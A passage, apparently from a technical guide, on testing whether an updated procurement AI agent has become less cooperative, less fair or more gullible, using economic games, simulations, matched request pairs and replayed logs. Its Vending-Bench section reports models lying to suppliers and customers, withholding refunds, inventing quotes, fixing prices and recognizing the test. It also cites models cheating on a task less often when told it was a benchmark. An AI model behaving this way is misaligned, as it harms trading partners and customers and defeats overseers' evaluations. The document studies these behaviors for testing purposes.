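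Each question states a goal that determines which answer is correct. An operator has to choose that goal, and a different choice can change the correct answer. For example, giving a scarce part to another department may be overcooperation if the goal is to meet production's targets, but sensible if the goal is the company's profit. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the right range. One language model wrote their questions and another rated them, and the two were within one level of each other on cooperativeness 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the scale is consistent, but it doesn't establish that an operator's agent should score 0.

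### Choosing a standard

Bhardwaj combines three partial oracles: comparisons between related inputs, a written contract for the agent's behavior, and the old version's record. An operator could also use human behavior or the law as a standard.

The old version is the easiest standard to use, because the operator already needs its baseline for the comparison and nobody has to agree on an ideal level of cooperation. Departments and suppliers have also adapted to it, so any large change would disrupt them. But the old version may have been too trusting or unfair, like the procurement agent, and a test that only measures change could then fail a new version for correcting the fault. Small losses can also add up. If each new version is compared only with the one before it, three updates that each lower sharing by 5 points would take it from 60% to 45% without failing a test. To prevent this,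 the operator can keep the original baseline and check every later version against it too.

A written policy can correct the old version's faults, and staff can read it and object to it. It works best for prohibitions, such as never paying in advance when the records contradict the request. It works less well for matters of degree, because a rule like "share stock where it is needed" doesn't set a rate of sharing.

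Some policies can use a standard from economics. Liang and Xu argue that a negotiating agent should be judged mainly on whether it serves its owner's interests, not on whether it bargains like a person. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and compared them with an equilibrium from game theory, in which each side does the best it can given what it believes about the other. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Accepting a loss is clearly a fault, even if the old version of the agent did it too.

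The equilibrium is less helpful for judging how the gains are divided. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A buyer might prefer 70% in a single deal, but not if it meant losing a supplier it needs for years. Also, the equilibrium is known only because the negotiation was simple enough to solve.

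Human behavior is a natural standard for an agent that takes over people's work, but average behavior in economic games is a poor target for the procurement agent. According to Affonso, people cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once, and offer about 40% of the money in ultimatum games, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. The procurement agent has more reason to cooperate because it meets the same twelve suppliers repeatedly. Human buyers also have favorites. It would be better to compare the agent with the company's own buyers on the same cases. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test of agents in a disrupted supply chain, plans a similar comparison with student teams that face the same rules and disruptions as the models.

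The law is binding and protects people the operator might otherwise ignore, but it mostly sets outer limits. Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices, for example, but no law determines how many spare parts one department should give another. The law can also be hard to apply to agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

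For most operators, it makes sense to use law and policy to set limits that apply to every version, and to use the old version as the standard for behavior the operator has examined and found acceptable. In the table, the limits on sharing and sound credit are relative to the old version, while the limit on the order gap is relative to equal treatment.

### When more cooperation or trust is a fault

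Cooperation between two parties can harm a third. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two AI sellers settled on an average price of \$1.80, 22% above the competitive level. They often mentioned stability and avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. A test that measured only how well the sellers cooperated would score them highly, even though their customers paid more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperative behavior, so a test for it must consider who benefits as well as the cooperation rate.

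The procurement agent could make a similar mistake. If it tells a supplier how much packaging the company will need next quarter, both sides can plan better. If it also reveals a rival's bid, the supplier can keep its price just below that figure. Counting how often the agent shares information would treat both as cooperation. *Colosseum* (2026) instead measures how much worse a group does on its shared objective when some members coordinate for a different purpose. For the procurement agent, that would mean checking what the company pays.

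Trust can likewise turn into gullibility, so the table has separate rows for sound and unsound credit. Suppose that nine out of ten requests for advance payment are sound. The old version approves 80% of the sound requests and 20% of the unsound ones, or 74% overall. The new version approves 90% and 60%, or 87% overall. It would pay three times as many of the requests it should refuse, but someone who saw only the combined figure might think it had become a friendlier partner to suppliers.

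### A changed disposition or a better understanding

If the new version grants fewer requests for stock, it might be giving less weight to other departments' needs, or it might be accounting for something the old version missed, such as a late delivery that will leave production short next week. These reasons call for different responses, even though the act is the same.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model values from how well it plans. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that sharing a part costs production 10 now and brings back 15 in favors next month. If the agent gives the future a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the value of sharing to production is

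$$-10 + 15w$$

An agent that cares only about production will share if $w = 1$, because the value is +5, and refuse if $w = 0.5$, because the value is −2.5. It cares about the same thing in both cases. Cooperation can also come from a mistaken belief about what the other side will do.

Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 different sets of priorities and had them play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. They used the models' choices to estimate their preferences and planning habits. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with standard economic tests did not do so consistently. An operator should therefore infer dispositions from decisions in realistic conflicts. The method still depends on assumptions about how a model plans, and different combinations of values and planning could produce the same choices.

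A simpler check is to state the overlooked fact plainly to both versions. If they now decide alike, the original difference probably came from a difference in understanding. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes another option, asking a model both what it will do and what it expects the other player to do. The answers may help explain a choice, though a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behavior.

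A drop beyond the margin should still trigger a review even if the agent reasoned well, because a department still went without the part it needed. But the operator can avoid many false alarms by defining the measure carefully. For example, the sharing row counts only requests where the other department needs the part more, and an agent that understands the situation better should grant more of those.

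### Who sets the margins

Medicine has long made this kind of decision in non-inferiority trials, where researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The European Medicines Agency requires them to justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no rule can cover every clinical situation.

For an agent, this suggests that test engineers shouldn't set the margins alone. They know how small a change they can detect and that a narrower margin needs more test runs, but the people who run purchasing know how much harm a change would do. Those people can judge a margin much more easily when it is converted from points into cases. For example, if the procurement agent gets 40 justified requests for stock a month, a fall of 5 points means two more refusals a month.

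Richter and colleagues suggest a more technical way to set the tolerance. In one experiment, they set it to the shift caused by changing only the model's sampling settings, and in another, to the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. These reference points show how large a change is relative to familiar ones, but not how much harm it does. Richter and colleagues also expect a regulator to want a stricter tolerance than an internal team would.

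Other departments have a strong claim to help set the margin for sharing, because a refusal hurts them and benefits the agent's own department. Suppliers also have a lot at stake, because a supplier could lose most of its orders when the model is updated, even if its offer hasn't changed. Affonso cites an experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45% of purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it in 6%.

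The operator could consult suppliers on the limit for dividing orders, and even publish it, because the objections to giving suppliers a say hardly apply to equal treatment. They apply to credit and price. Suppliers negotiate against the operator, so they would naturally prefer an agent that pays early and concedes more, and a dishonest supplier could exploit knowledge of how often the agent approves unsound requests. The operator could therefore keep the details of its credit checks private.

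The operator can consult its staff and suppliers without giving them a veto. The EMA, for example, opened a draft of its new guideline on non-inferiority trials to public comment from November 2025 to May 2026. Prescrire (2024), a publisher that campaigns for patients' interests, had already commented on the plan for the guideline, but the agency still makes the final decision.

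## Economic games as test items

An economic game is a short decision problem in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Economists have long used such games to study cooperation, trust and fairness in people. They are well suited to comparing two versions of an agent because both versions can face the same choices, and the rules determine in advance which choice is cooperative, so nobody has to interpret the wording of a reply.

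### Five games and their measures

Most tests of cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's standard form, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting than by cooperating, by 2 points if the other player cooperates and by 1 point if the other defects. The basic measure is the cooperation rate, and with repeated rounds the tester can also calculate the reciprocation and forgiveness rates.

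The exact payoffs affect what a game measures. In Affonso's harshest variant, a lone defector earns 7 points, so two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Players who each cooperate only half the time may have found the best arrangement for both, so this variant is a poor measure of selfishness in repeated play.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, use a version in which three players each decide whether to put 10 points into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor $r$, and all three share it equally, so player $i$ earns

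$$\pi_i = \frac{r \times 10k}{3} - 10\,s_i$$

where $k$ is the number of players who contribute, and $s_i$ is 1 if player $i$ contributes and 0 otherwise. With $r = 2$, each player gains 10 points if all three contribute. If one holds back, that player gains 13.3 and the other two gain only 3.3 each. The measure is the average contribution. Changing $r$ changes the price of cooperating: a contributor gives up 6.3 points when $r = 1.1$, but only 0.3 when $r = 2.9$. Playing at several values therefore shows how much cost an agent will bear for the group.

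In the trust game, an investor starts with 10 tokens and can send any number of them to a trustee. The amount triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends 6 tokens, the trustee receives 18. If the trustee then returns 9, the investor ends up with 13 tokens and the trustee with 9. The amount sent measures trust and the share returned measures trustworthiness, so the agent should play both roles. According to Affonso, people send about half of their tokens and return about 37% of the tripled amount. An average investor who sends 5 tokens therefore gets back only about 5.6.

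Sending more is not always better, because the trustee may keep it all. A tester can separate sound trust from gullibility by showing the agent each trustee's record and measuring how much more it sends to a trustee that has always returned a fair share than to one that has kept everything.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. When the agent proposes, the tester records its offer. When the agent responds, the tester presents fixed offers, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens, each in a new session, and records the lowest one the agent usually accepts. This rejection threshold shows how much the agent will give up to refuse an unequal split.

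In the dictator game, the second player can't reject the offer, so the first player can keep everything without risk. Affonso puts typical human gifts at 20% to 30% of the total, compared with offers of 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game. The gap is roughly the part of an offer that guards against rejection. Suppose a new version still offers 45 tokens in the ultimatum game, but its gift in the dictator game falls from 30 tokens to 5. It has become less generous to people who can't reject its offers, and the ultimatum game alone would not reveal this.

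The table matches each game to a decision that the procurement agent might face.

| Game | Measures | Similar decision at work |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, reciprocation and forgiveness rates | Swapping scarce parts with another department every month |
| Public goods | Average contribution | Adding stock to a reserve that all departments share |
| Trust | Amount sent, share returned | Paying a supplier in advance, or keeping a promise to one that has reserved capacity |
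| Ultimatum | Offer, rejection threshold | Agreeing a price with a supplier that can walk away |
| Dictator | Share given | Compensating a small supplier for a canceled order |

### One test run

Suppose the operator wants the procurement agent to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, first running on the old model and then on the new one. Affonso builds each prompt from three parts: the rules, with the payoffs in words; the history of all earlier rounds; and a request for the next choice. If the agent's harness has a memory, the tester should reset it after each game, or the agent may retaliate against one opponent for what an earlier one did.

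The prompt labels the two options with neutral letters such as J and F, or Q and X. Affonso draws the pair of letters at random for each game and varies the order in which the options appear. Otherwise, a habit of choosing the first option or a particular letter could look like a social disposition. Huynh and colleagues also avoid loaded words, but "Option A" always means defecting in their prisoner's dilemma, so a model that simply favors A would look selfish.

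The opponent is usually a script. A script that always cooperates shows whether the agent exploits it, and one that always defects shows how soon the agent stops losing points to it. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, shows whether the agent can keep cooperation going. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first. If the agent plays ordinary tit-for-tat against it, the two will take turns exploiting each other until the game ends, so this variant is a good test of forgiveness. Affonso uses 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, but a smaller set would be enough because some are nearly the same.

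Scripted opponents behave the same way for every model only if their scripts ignore the agent's moves, though Affonso describes their behavior as identical for all models. Tit-for-tat copies the agent, so a version that defects early will face more defections for the rest of the game. The tester should include some opponents that play a fixed sequence, so that both versions get the same number of chances to reciprocate and forgive.

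Affonso's models played without standing instructions, so the results describe the models alone. An operator should run the games in its own harness, with the same instructions, memory and settings for both versions. It should also count replies that contain no clear choice. Affonso excluded these, which had little effect because they made up less than 1% of the total. But if the new version refuses to choose in a tenth of its games, excluding those games could hide the change the operator is looking for.

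The tester then repeats each game many times with each version.

### Why the average is not enough

Two versions can have the same cooperation rate and still behave quite differently. In this example, the opponent plays a fixed sequence, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
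| Version A | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Version B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Version A opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move. Version B cooperates for seven rounds and then defects, whatever the opponent does. Both cooperate 70% of the time, and their scores don't distinguish the versions either. With Affonso's standard payoffs, both versions and their opponents earn 26 points each.

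The two versions do differ in their reciprocation and forgiveness rates. In the first nine rounds, the opponent cooperates six times and defects three times. Version A cooperates after all six cooperative moves and after none of the defections. Version B cooperates after five of the cooperative moves and one of the defections. Only version A cooperates in the last round.

Each rate differs by just one decision, so this game alone would not justify calling version B more forgiving. B doesn't respond to the opponent at all. A's last move doesn't show that it cooperates when retaliation is impossible, because it would have defected if the opponent had defected in round nine. The two versions differ much more clearly against other opponents. A cooperates 10% of the time against one that always defects and 100% of the time against one that always cooperates, while B cooperates 70% of the time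 against both.

Huynh and colleagues identify the strategy behind a sequence of moves as well as measuring rates. They trained a classifier on artificial games played by four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defecting, with occasional random errors. They then used it to label language models' play. These labels are easy to read, but they can be misleading when an agent follows none of the standard strategies. In the example, version B's moves match tit-for-tat in eight rounds out of ten and constant cooperation in only seven, so a classifier that had to choose might treat B as a slightly erratic copy of A. Huynh and colleagues reduce this risk by setting aside low-confidence labels for separate study.

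The average can also hide a difference in how an agent treats regular and new partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing. One model, Phi, came close to the human rate with fixed partners but diverged from it when partners changed. Another, Qwen, always cooperated in both settings. An operator whose agent deals with both regular suppliers and strangers should test both settings and record the difference.

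A similar problem arises with groups. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated, with LLM agents, an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. In a grid where each player had four neighbors, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time. In both cases, cooperation fell after the early rounds and then leveled off.

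People and copies of the model were less alike as individual players. Cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the copies. The copies also followed different rules. For example, after defecting, people in the grid were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbors had cooperated, while the copies were less likely to. A company that runs one agent in each department could see a similar reversal after an update, even if the total amount of sharing barely changed.

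### Stability within one interaction

An agent that cooperates half the time might cooperate consistently with half of its partners, or it might switch every round with all of them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured switching by counting how often a player's choice differed from its choice in the previous round. Four small open models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, cover story and communication setting.

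Without messages, players switched 63.8% of the time. Chance can't explain a rate this high. A player that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ in every round, regardless of what came before, switches at an expected rate of

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 50%. The models were alternating systematically. About nine in ten players run by Qwen 2.5 7B switched after every single round, and they did this even in games where constant cooperation would have earned them more.

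When each player could first send a non-binding one-sentence message, switching fell to 18.9%. The drop was 83 points for Qwen, 74 for Granite, 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In a few games with a social or team cover story, messages made play less steady. All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the figures are a weak guide to the models that companies now use for agents. Still, the result is a reason to allow messages in a test, because agents at work usually exchange them and a silent game might show erratic behavior that their partners would never see.

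A high switching rate isn't always a fault. In the ten-round example, version A switches four times and version B only once, but each of A's switches follows a change by the opponent. The tester should therefore read the switching rate together with the reciprocation and forgiveness rates.

### Whether game behavior carries over to work

Even for people, the link between behavior in games and everyday conduct is uncertain. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which uses two economic games, acknowledges legitimate doubts about how well they map onto real behavior. Small changes in a game's design can also affect how people play. For example, people act less generously in the dictator game when the rules allow them to take money as well as give it.

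Even a change of wording can change language models' choices. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games and decision problems, changing the story and style but not the rules or payoffs. Within each description, they varied the amounts at stake and recorded the models' choices. They used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicts a choice from the stakes, then applied it to a description they had left out. For comparison, they fitted a second formula to the choices made under that description.

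If wording made no difference, the two formulas would agree. Dong and colleagues measured their disagreement by the total variation distance:

$$d = \max_f \left|\,\bar f_P - \bar f_Q\,\right|$$

$P$ is the joint distribution of predictions and actual choices under the first formula, and $Q$ is the same under the second. The function $f$ can be any function that gives each pair of prediction and choice a score from 0 to 1, and $\bar f_P$ and $\bar f_Q$ are its average scores under $P$ and $Q$. The distance is the largest gap between these averages that any such function could produce, so it is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

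The average distance was 0.349, and distances were largest for the games that matter most here: 0.464 for the public goods game, 0.480 for the ultimatum game, and 0.525 for both the dictator and trust games. Choices between lotteries carried over well, with a distance of 0.052. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326 but increased it for the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did well, but Dong and colleagues tested it on only three games, none of which involved generosity or trust.

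The distance is a worst case and can be large even when the two formulas make only slightly different predictions, so these figures do not mean that a third or half of all choices changed with the wording. In a separate analysis, adding the wording to a prediction based on the stakes explained only 3 to 8 percentage points more of the variation in choices. The models were also small or old by current standards. Some differences in wording may justify different choices, since a person might reasonably treat a colleague differently from an anonymous participant even when the payoffs are equal.

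Dong and colleagues tested whether a model's level of behavior carries over. An operator testing an update needs only the difference between two versions to carry over, which is a weaker requirement. For example, the old version might contribute 60% under one wording and 30% under another, while the new version contributes 45% and 15%. Each version's level changes with the wording, but the new version contributes 15 points less under both. The tester should play each game with both versions in many wordings and check whether the difference keeps the same direction. Affonso planned to test different cover stories but did not do so at scale, so it is uncertain how far the changes between released versions depend on the wording.

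The kind of game also affects the results. Abels and colleagues found that standard economic tests were a poor guide to how their models played repeated games. In one-off allocation tasks similar to the dictator game, all three models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the repeated games they gave it almost none. This gap also appeared in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. A dictator game could therefore make the procurement agent look much more considerate than it would be in a dispute over parts.

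Direct comparisons between games and realistic work are rare. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not checked whether game results predict performance in realistic collaborative tasks, and finds that they do for teams of models doing scientific work. This is encouraging, particularly because members of these teams, like players in the games, must decide whether to use limited resources for the group or for themselves. But a team's performance reflects skill as well as cooperation. A link across different models also doesn't establish that a ten-point drop in a game between two versions of a model will lead to a similar drop in realistic work.

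Standard games also leave out a common kind of cooperation, in which agents help others at no loss to themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies this with a task in which agents can share or withhold information without affecting their own payoff, so self-interest can't explain a failure to help. The procurement agent faces this situation whenever it learns that a delivery will be late and another department is waiting for the same truck. It might cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma and still not tell the other department.

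### Games that models already know

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so language models have learned it from their training data. Their written reasoning in Affonso's games uses textbook terms. GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected, used the word "equilibrium" 2.7 times per 1,000 words, three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. A new version that has learned the textbook answer better might defect more in the test without treating suppliers any differently.

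Neutral labels help only a little, because a model can still recognize a game from its payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the options green and brown to disguise the game, but kept the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma. A stronger check is to rearrange the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into a harmony game, in which cooperating always earns more than defecting. In the version that Lorè and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 5 points each, a lone cooperator earns 3, a lone defector earns 1 and two defectors earn nothing. An agent that still defects has either misread the rules or followed a remembered answer, so its defections in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of selfishness.

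### Games as a first check

The main advantage of games is that they are cheap. Affonso's experiment cost about \$1,950, an average of just under 4 cents a game, though games with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 15 cents each. At 15 cents a game, an operator could have two versions of an agent play five games against ten opponents, 20 times each, for about \$300. Adding the agent's instructions to the prompts would raise the cost, but probably not enough to matter to most companies. The scoring is exact, and the operator can reuse the games for every later version.

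This makes games a good way to find differences that deserve a closer look. If the new version stops forgiving defections across many wordings and opponents, the operator should check how it treats a supplier after one late delivery. Finding no difference is less informative, because the prompt for a game includes the payoffs and makes clear that the agent has a choice to make. At work, the agent has to notice for itself that another department needs the part. The trust game shows how much the agent will risk on a partner whose record is in the prompt, but not whether it would search the company's files for that record before paying.

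## Simulations and replays of the agent's own work

Operators can also test an agent in conditions closer to its real work than an economic game. In a simulation, the old and new versions of the agent do their job in an artificial workplace with the same suppliers, customers and colleagues. In a replay, the tester gives the new version situations that the old version faced in real work. Testers can also use matched pairs of tasks that differ only in who asks or who benefits, so that a difference between the results indicates unequal treatment.

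### How to build a simulation

To simulate a month of the procurement agent's work, the tester first copies the company's stock list, price records and supplier files into a separate system and connects the agent's usual tools to the copy. The agent can then place orders, make payments and send emails without affecting anyone outside the test. Both versions of the agent start with the same records and memory.

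Next, the tester creates the counterparts. Each supplier needs some facts that the agent can't see, such as its lowest acceptable price and whether it really has the goods. A fixed script can make the supplier ask for advance payment on day 5, for example, and threaten to cancel on day 8 if no money has arrived. Scripts cost little to run, but they can't answer questions that the tester didn't foresee. A language model playing the supplier can answer almost anything, but it adds randomness and has its own social dispositions. The tester should therefore pin the model's version and enforce the important limits with ordinary code. If the supplier's lowest price is \$4.10 a unit, the code should block any lower price that the model agrees to.

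The tester then schedules events that create conflicts. On day 12, the maintenance department asks for a bearing that production has in stock, and on day 15 a delivery does not arrive. Each version works through the month many times, and the tester resets everything between runs.

The score is based on what happened to the parts, the money and the promises. This is easier to judge in a simulation than in real work because the tester knows the truth. For example, if a supplier lies about having shipped the goods, the tester knows it's a lie, having written it, and can judge whether an advance payment was sound without guessing.

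Over a month, the same suppliers can treat two versions of the agent quite differently. A version that haggles harder may annoy more of them and get fewer favors later. If the operator wants the total effect of the update, the result should include this difference. To find out how each version responds to an annoyed supplier, the tester needs separate runs in which the supplier is annoyed from the start.

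### Vending-Bench, version by version

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built a simulation of this kind called *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent gets \$500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of \$2. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They compete for the same customers but can also email and trade with each other, which gives them the chance to fix prices.

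Andon Labs has run these tests on successive Claude models and described how each model treated the others involved. The balances in the table are averages over five or six years in which the model worked alone.

| Version | Refunds to customers | Claims to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Lied about them | Lied about exclusivity | Formed them | \$8,018 |
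| Opus 4.7 | Paid none | Invented rival quotes | Formed them | \$10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | No lies found | No lies found | Made them, but less often | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | No figure | Invented a rival quote | Started all of them in five arena games | Below Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | \$8.54 in six arena games | Invented rival quotes | Proposed or joined them in all six arena games | \$11,182 |
| Opus 5.5 | Refused them | Invented past prices | None in four arena games | \$9,235 |

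Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", including lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Andon Labs found the same misconduct in Opus 4.7, which received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them.

Opus 4.8 behaved much better but did worse business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model did not deceive anyone and that its only misconduct was price-fixing, which it did less than before. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than \$9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. If the procurement agent changed in this way, a test of its honesty would show an improvement, but the row for unsound credit would show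 a serious regression.

Part of the drop in earnings came from the reasoning effort setting. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as at the next level down, so it filled its context, the text it can take in at once, more often and had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot things as a result. At the lower effort it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The losses to scams might have the same cause, so an operator who sees a change like this should repeat the simulation at another effort level before attributing the change to the new model.

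Fable 5 followed twelve days later, and some of the deception returned. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices. In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur about one time in ten.

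Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to collude. After adjusting for email volume, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 still wrote messages about coordination at more than double the rate of Opus 4.8. An operator should also adjust for volume, because an update that makes an agent send more emails will raise the count of almost anything it can do in an email.

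TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cites Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 paid customers \$8.54 in refunds over six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid \$655 and still won. Refusing refunds was evidently not necessary for success. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. The tester should divide these counts by the number of truces each model made, since a model that makes none can't break any. Breaking a truce also helps customers when the agreement was to keep prices high.

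Opus 5.5 did not collude as Opus 5 had, but other misconduct continued, including deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs and four arena games for each of the three models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its rivals were different from those of Opus 5, but a lack of partners alone does not explain the change, because Opus 5.5 turned down opportunities to collude. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months. In another, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had made up.

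Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. An operator could use the same rule for the procurement agent. Without it, an update that only weakened the agent's memory would look like a loss of honesty.

OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Sol earned 93% as much as Astra, and a simulated year costs \$104 with Sol and \$810 with Astra. A company might well switch to Sol because of those figures, which don't show how Sol treated suppliers.

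Fable 5.2 came out in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, ranks it 12th with \$9,628, behind Gemini 4 Carbon's \$16,484. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also recognized the test and suspected that its trading partners were fake, so its treatment of them is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones.

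### How far these results apply elsewhere

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the agent to make profit its primary goal and tells it that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. Few companies would give a purchasing agent that goal without also giving it rules on refunds and honest dealing. Reporting a problem had no effect because every email to management got the same automatic reply, according to TechRepublic. The results show how these models behave under heavy pressure to earn, and the refund figures don't predict how an agent with a refund policy would behave.

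Differences between versions should be more reliable than the absolute levels, because every model pursued the same goal. But one line in the prompt can change the size of a difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which two versions of Fable could pass a task by cheating. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53% and 7%, so the gap doubled from 23 points to 46. These are quick, tentative results from a single task, but they are a good reason for an operator to run its simulation with the agent's real instructions. The operator could then repeat the runs with extra pressure, such as a demand to cut costs by a tenth before the end of the quarter.

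The Vending-Bench record has other weaknesses as a comparison of versions, because both the arena's line-up and the measures changed from one Claude model to the next. For example, refunds are given as a dollar amount for Opus 5 but only described for Opus 5.5, so readers can't tell from the table which model was more generous. An operator can avoid these problems by choosing the counterparts and measures before the first run and keeping them for later updates.

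Long simulations are also expensive. A simulated year with Opus 5.5 costs \$476, so running two similarly priced versions six times each would cost about \$5,700, compared with a few hundred dollars for a large set of games. Most operators would learn more from many short simulations than from six long ones, unless the behavior they care about takes months to develop.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs apply metamorphic testing to fairness. The tester writes a task, then makes a copy with one detail changed. Suppose a colleague asks the procurement agent for six bearings that production may need next week. The request comes from a department head in one copy and a trainee in the other, with the same quantity, reason and wording. The agent gets each copy in a separate session with its memory reset, because an agent that sees both may notice the comparison and even out its answers. The tester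 writes many pairs, with different parts and reasons, and gives them all to both versions of the agent.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Granted to department heads | Granted to trainees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 64% | 56% | 8 points |
| New version | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

The effect of the update on equal treatment is the change in the gap:

$$(75 - 45) - (64 - 56) = 22 \text{ points}$$

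Both versions grant 60% of the requests overall, so the limits on sharing stock would not catch this.

It is hard to change only one thing between the two copies of a request. A department head may be authorized to take stock when a trainee is not, and then it is reasonable for the agent to treat them differently. The tester can rule this out by stating in both copies that the sender is authorized. A supplier's name may also suggest its size or country, so using several names of each kind makes it less likely that one odd association explains the result. The tester can also show some pairs to experienced buyers and ask whether they see any good reason to treat the two requests differently.

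Pairs can also vary who benefits. Suppose an invoice contains a \$400 mistake that costs the company money in one copy and the supplier money in the other. An agent that almost always reports the first mistake but reports the second only half the time is more honest when honesty benefits the company, and a single invoice would not reveal this difference. GPT-6 Sol's habit of keeping goods it had not paid for suggests this pair is worth including.

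The tester can also vary the purpose of the work. For example, they could ask for the same price comparison twice, once to choose a supplier and once to check the agent's own past orders, and see whether the agent is equally thorough both times.

### Replaying recorded work

Simulated tasks are only as realistic as their writers can make them, but the operator's logs already contain thousands of real tasks. To replay one, the tester finds a point where the old version had to decide something and collects the instructions, messages, tool results and memory notes it had at that point. The new version gets the same material and makes its own choice. The harness records that choice but doesn't carry it out, because doing so might, for example, send a supplier an email about an old order.

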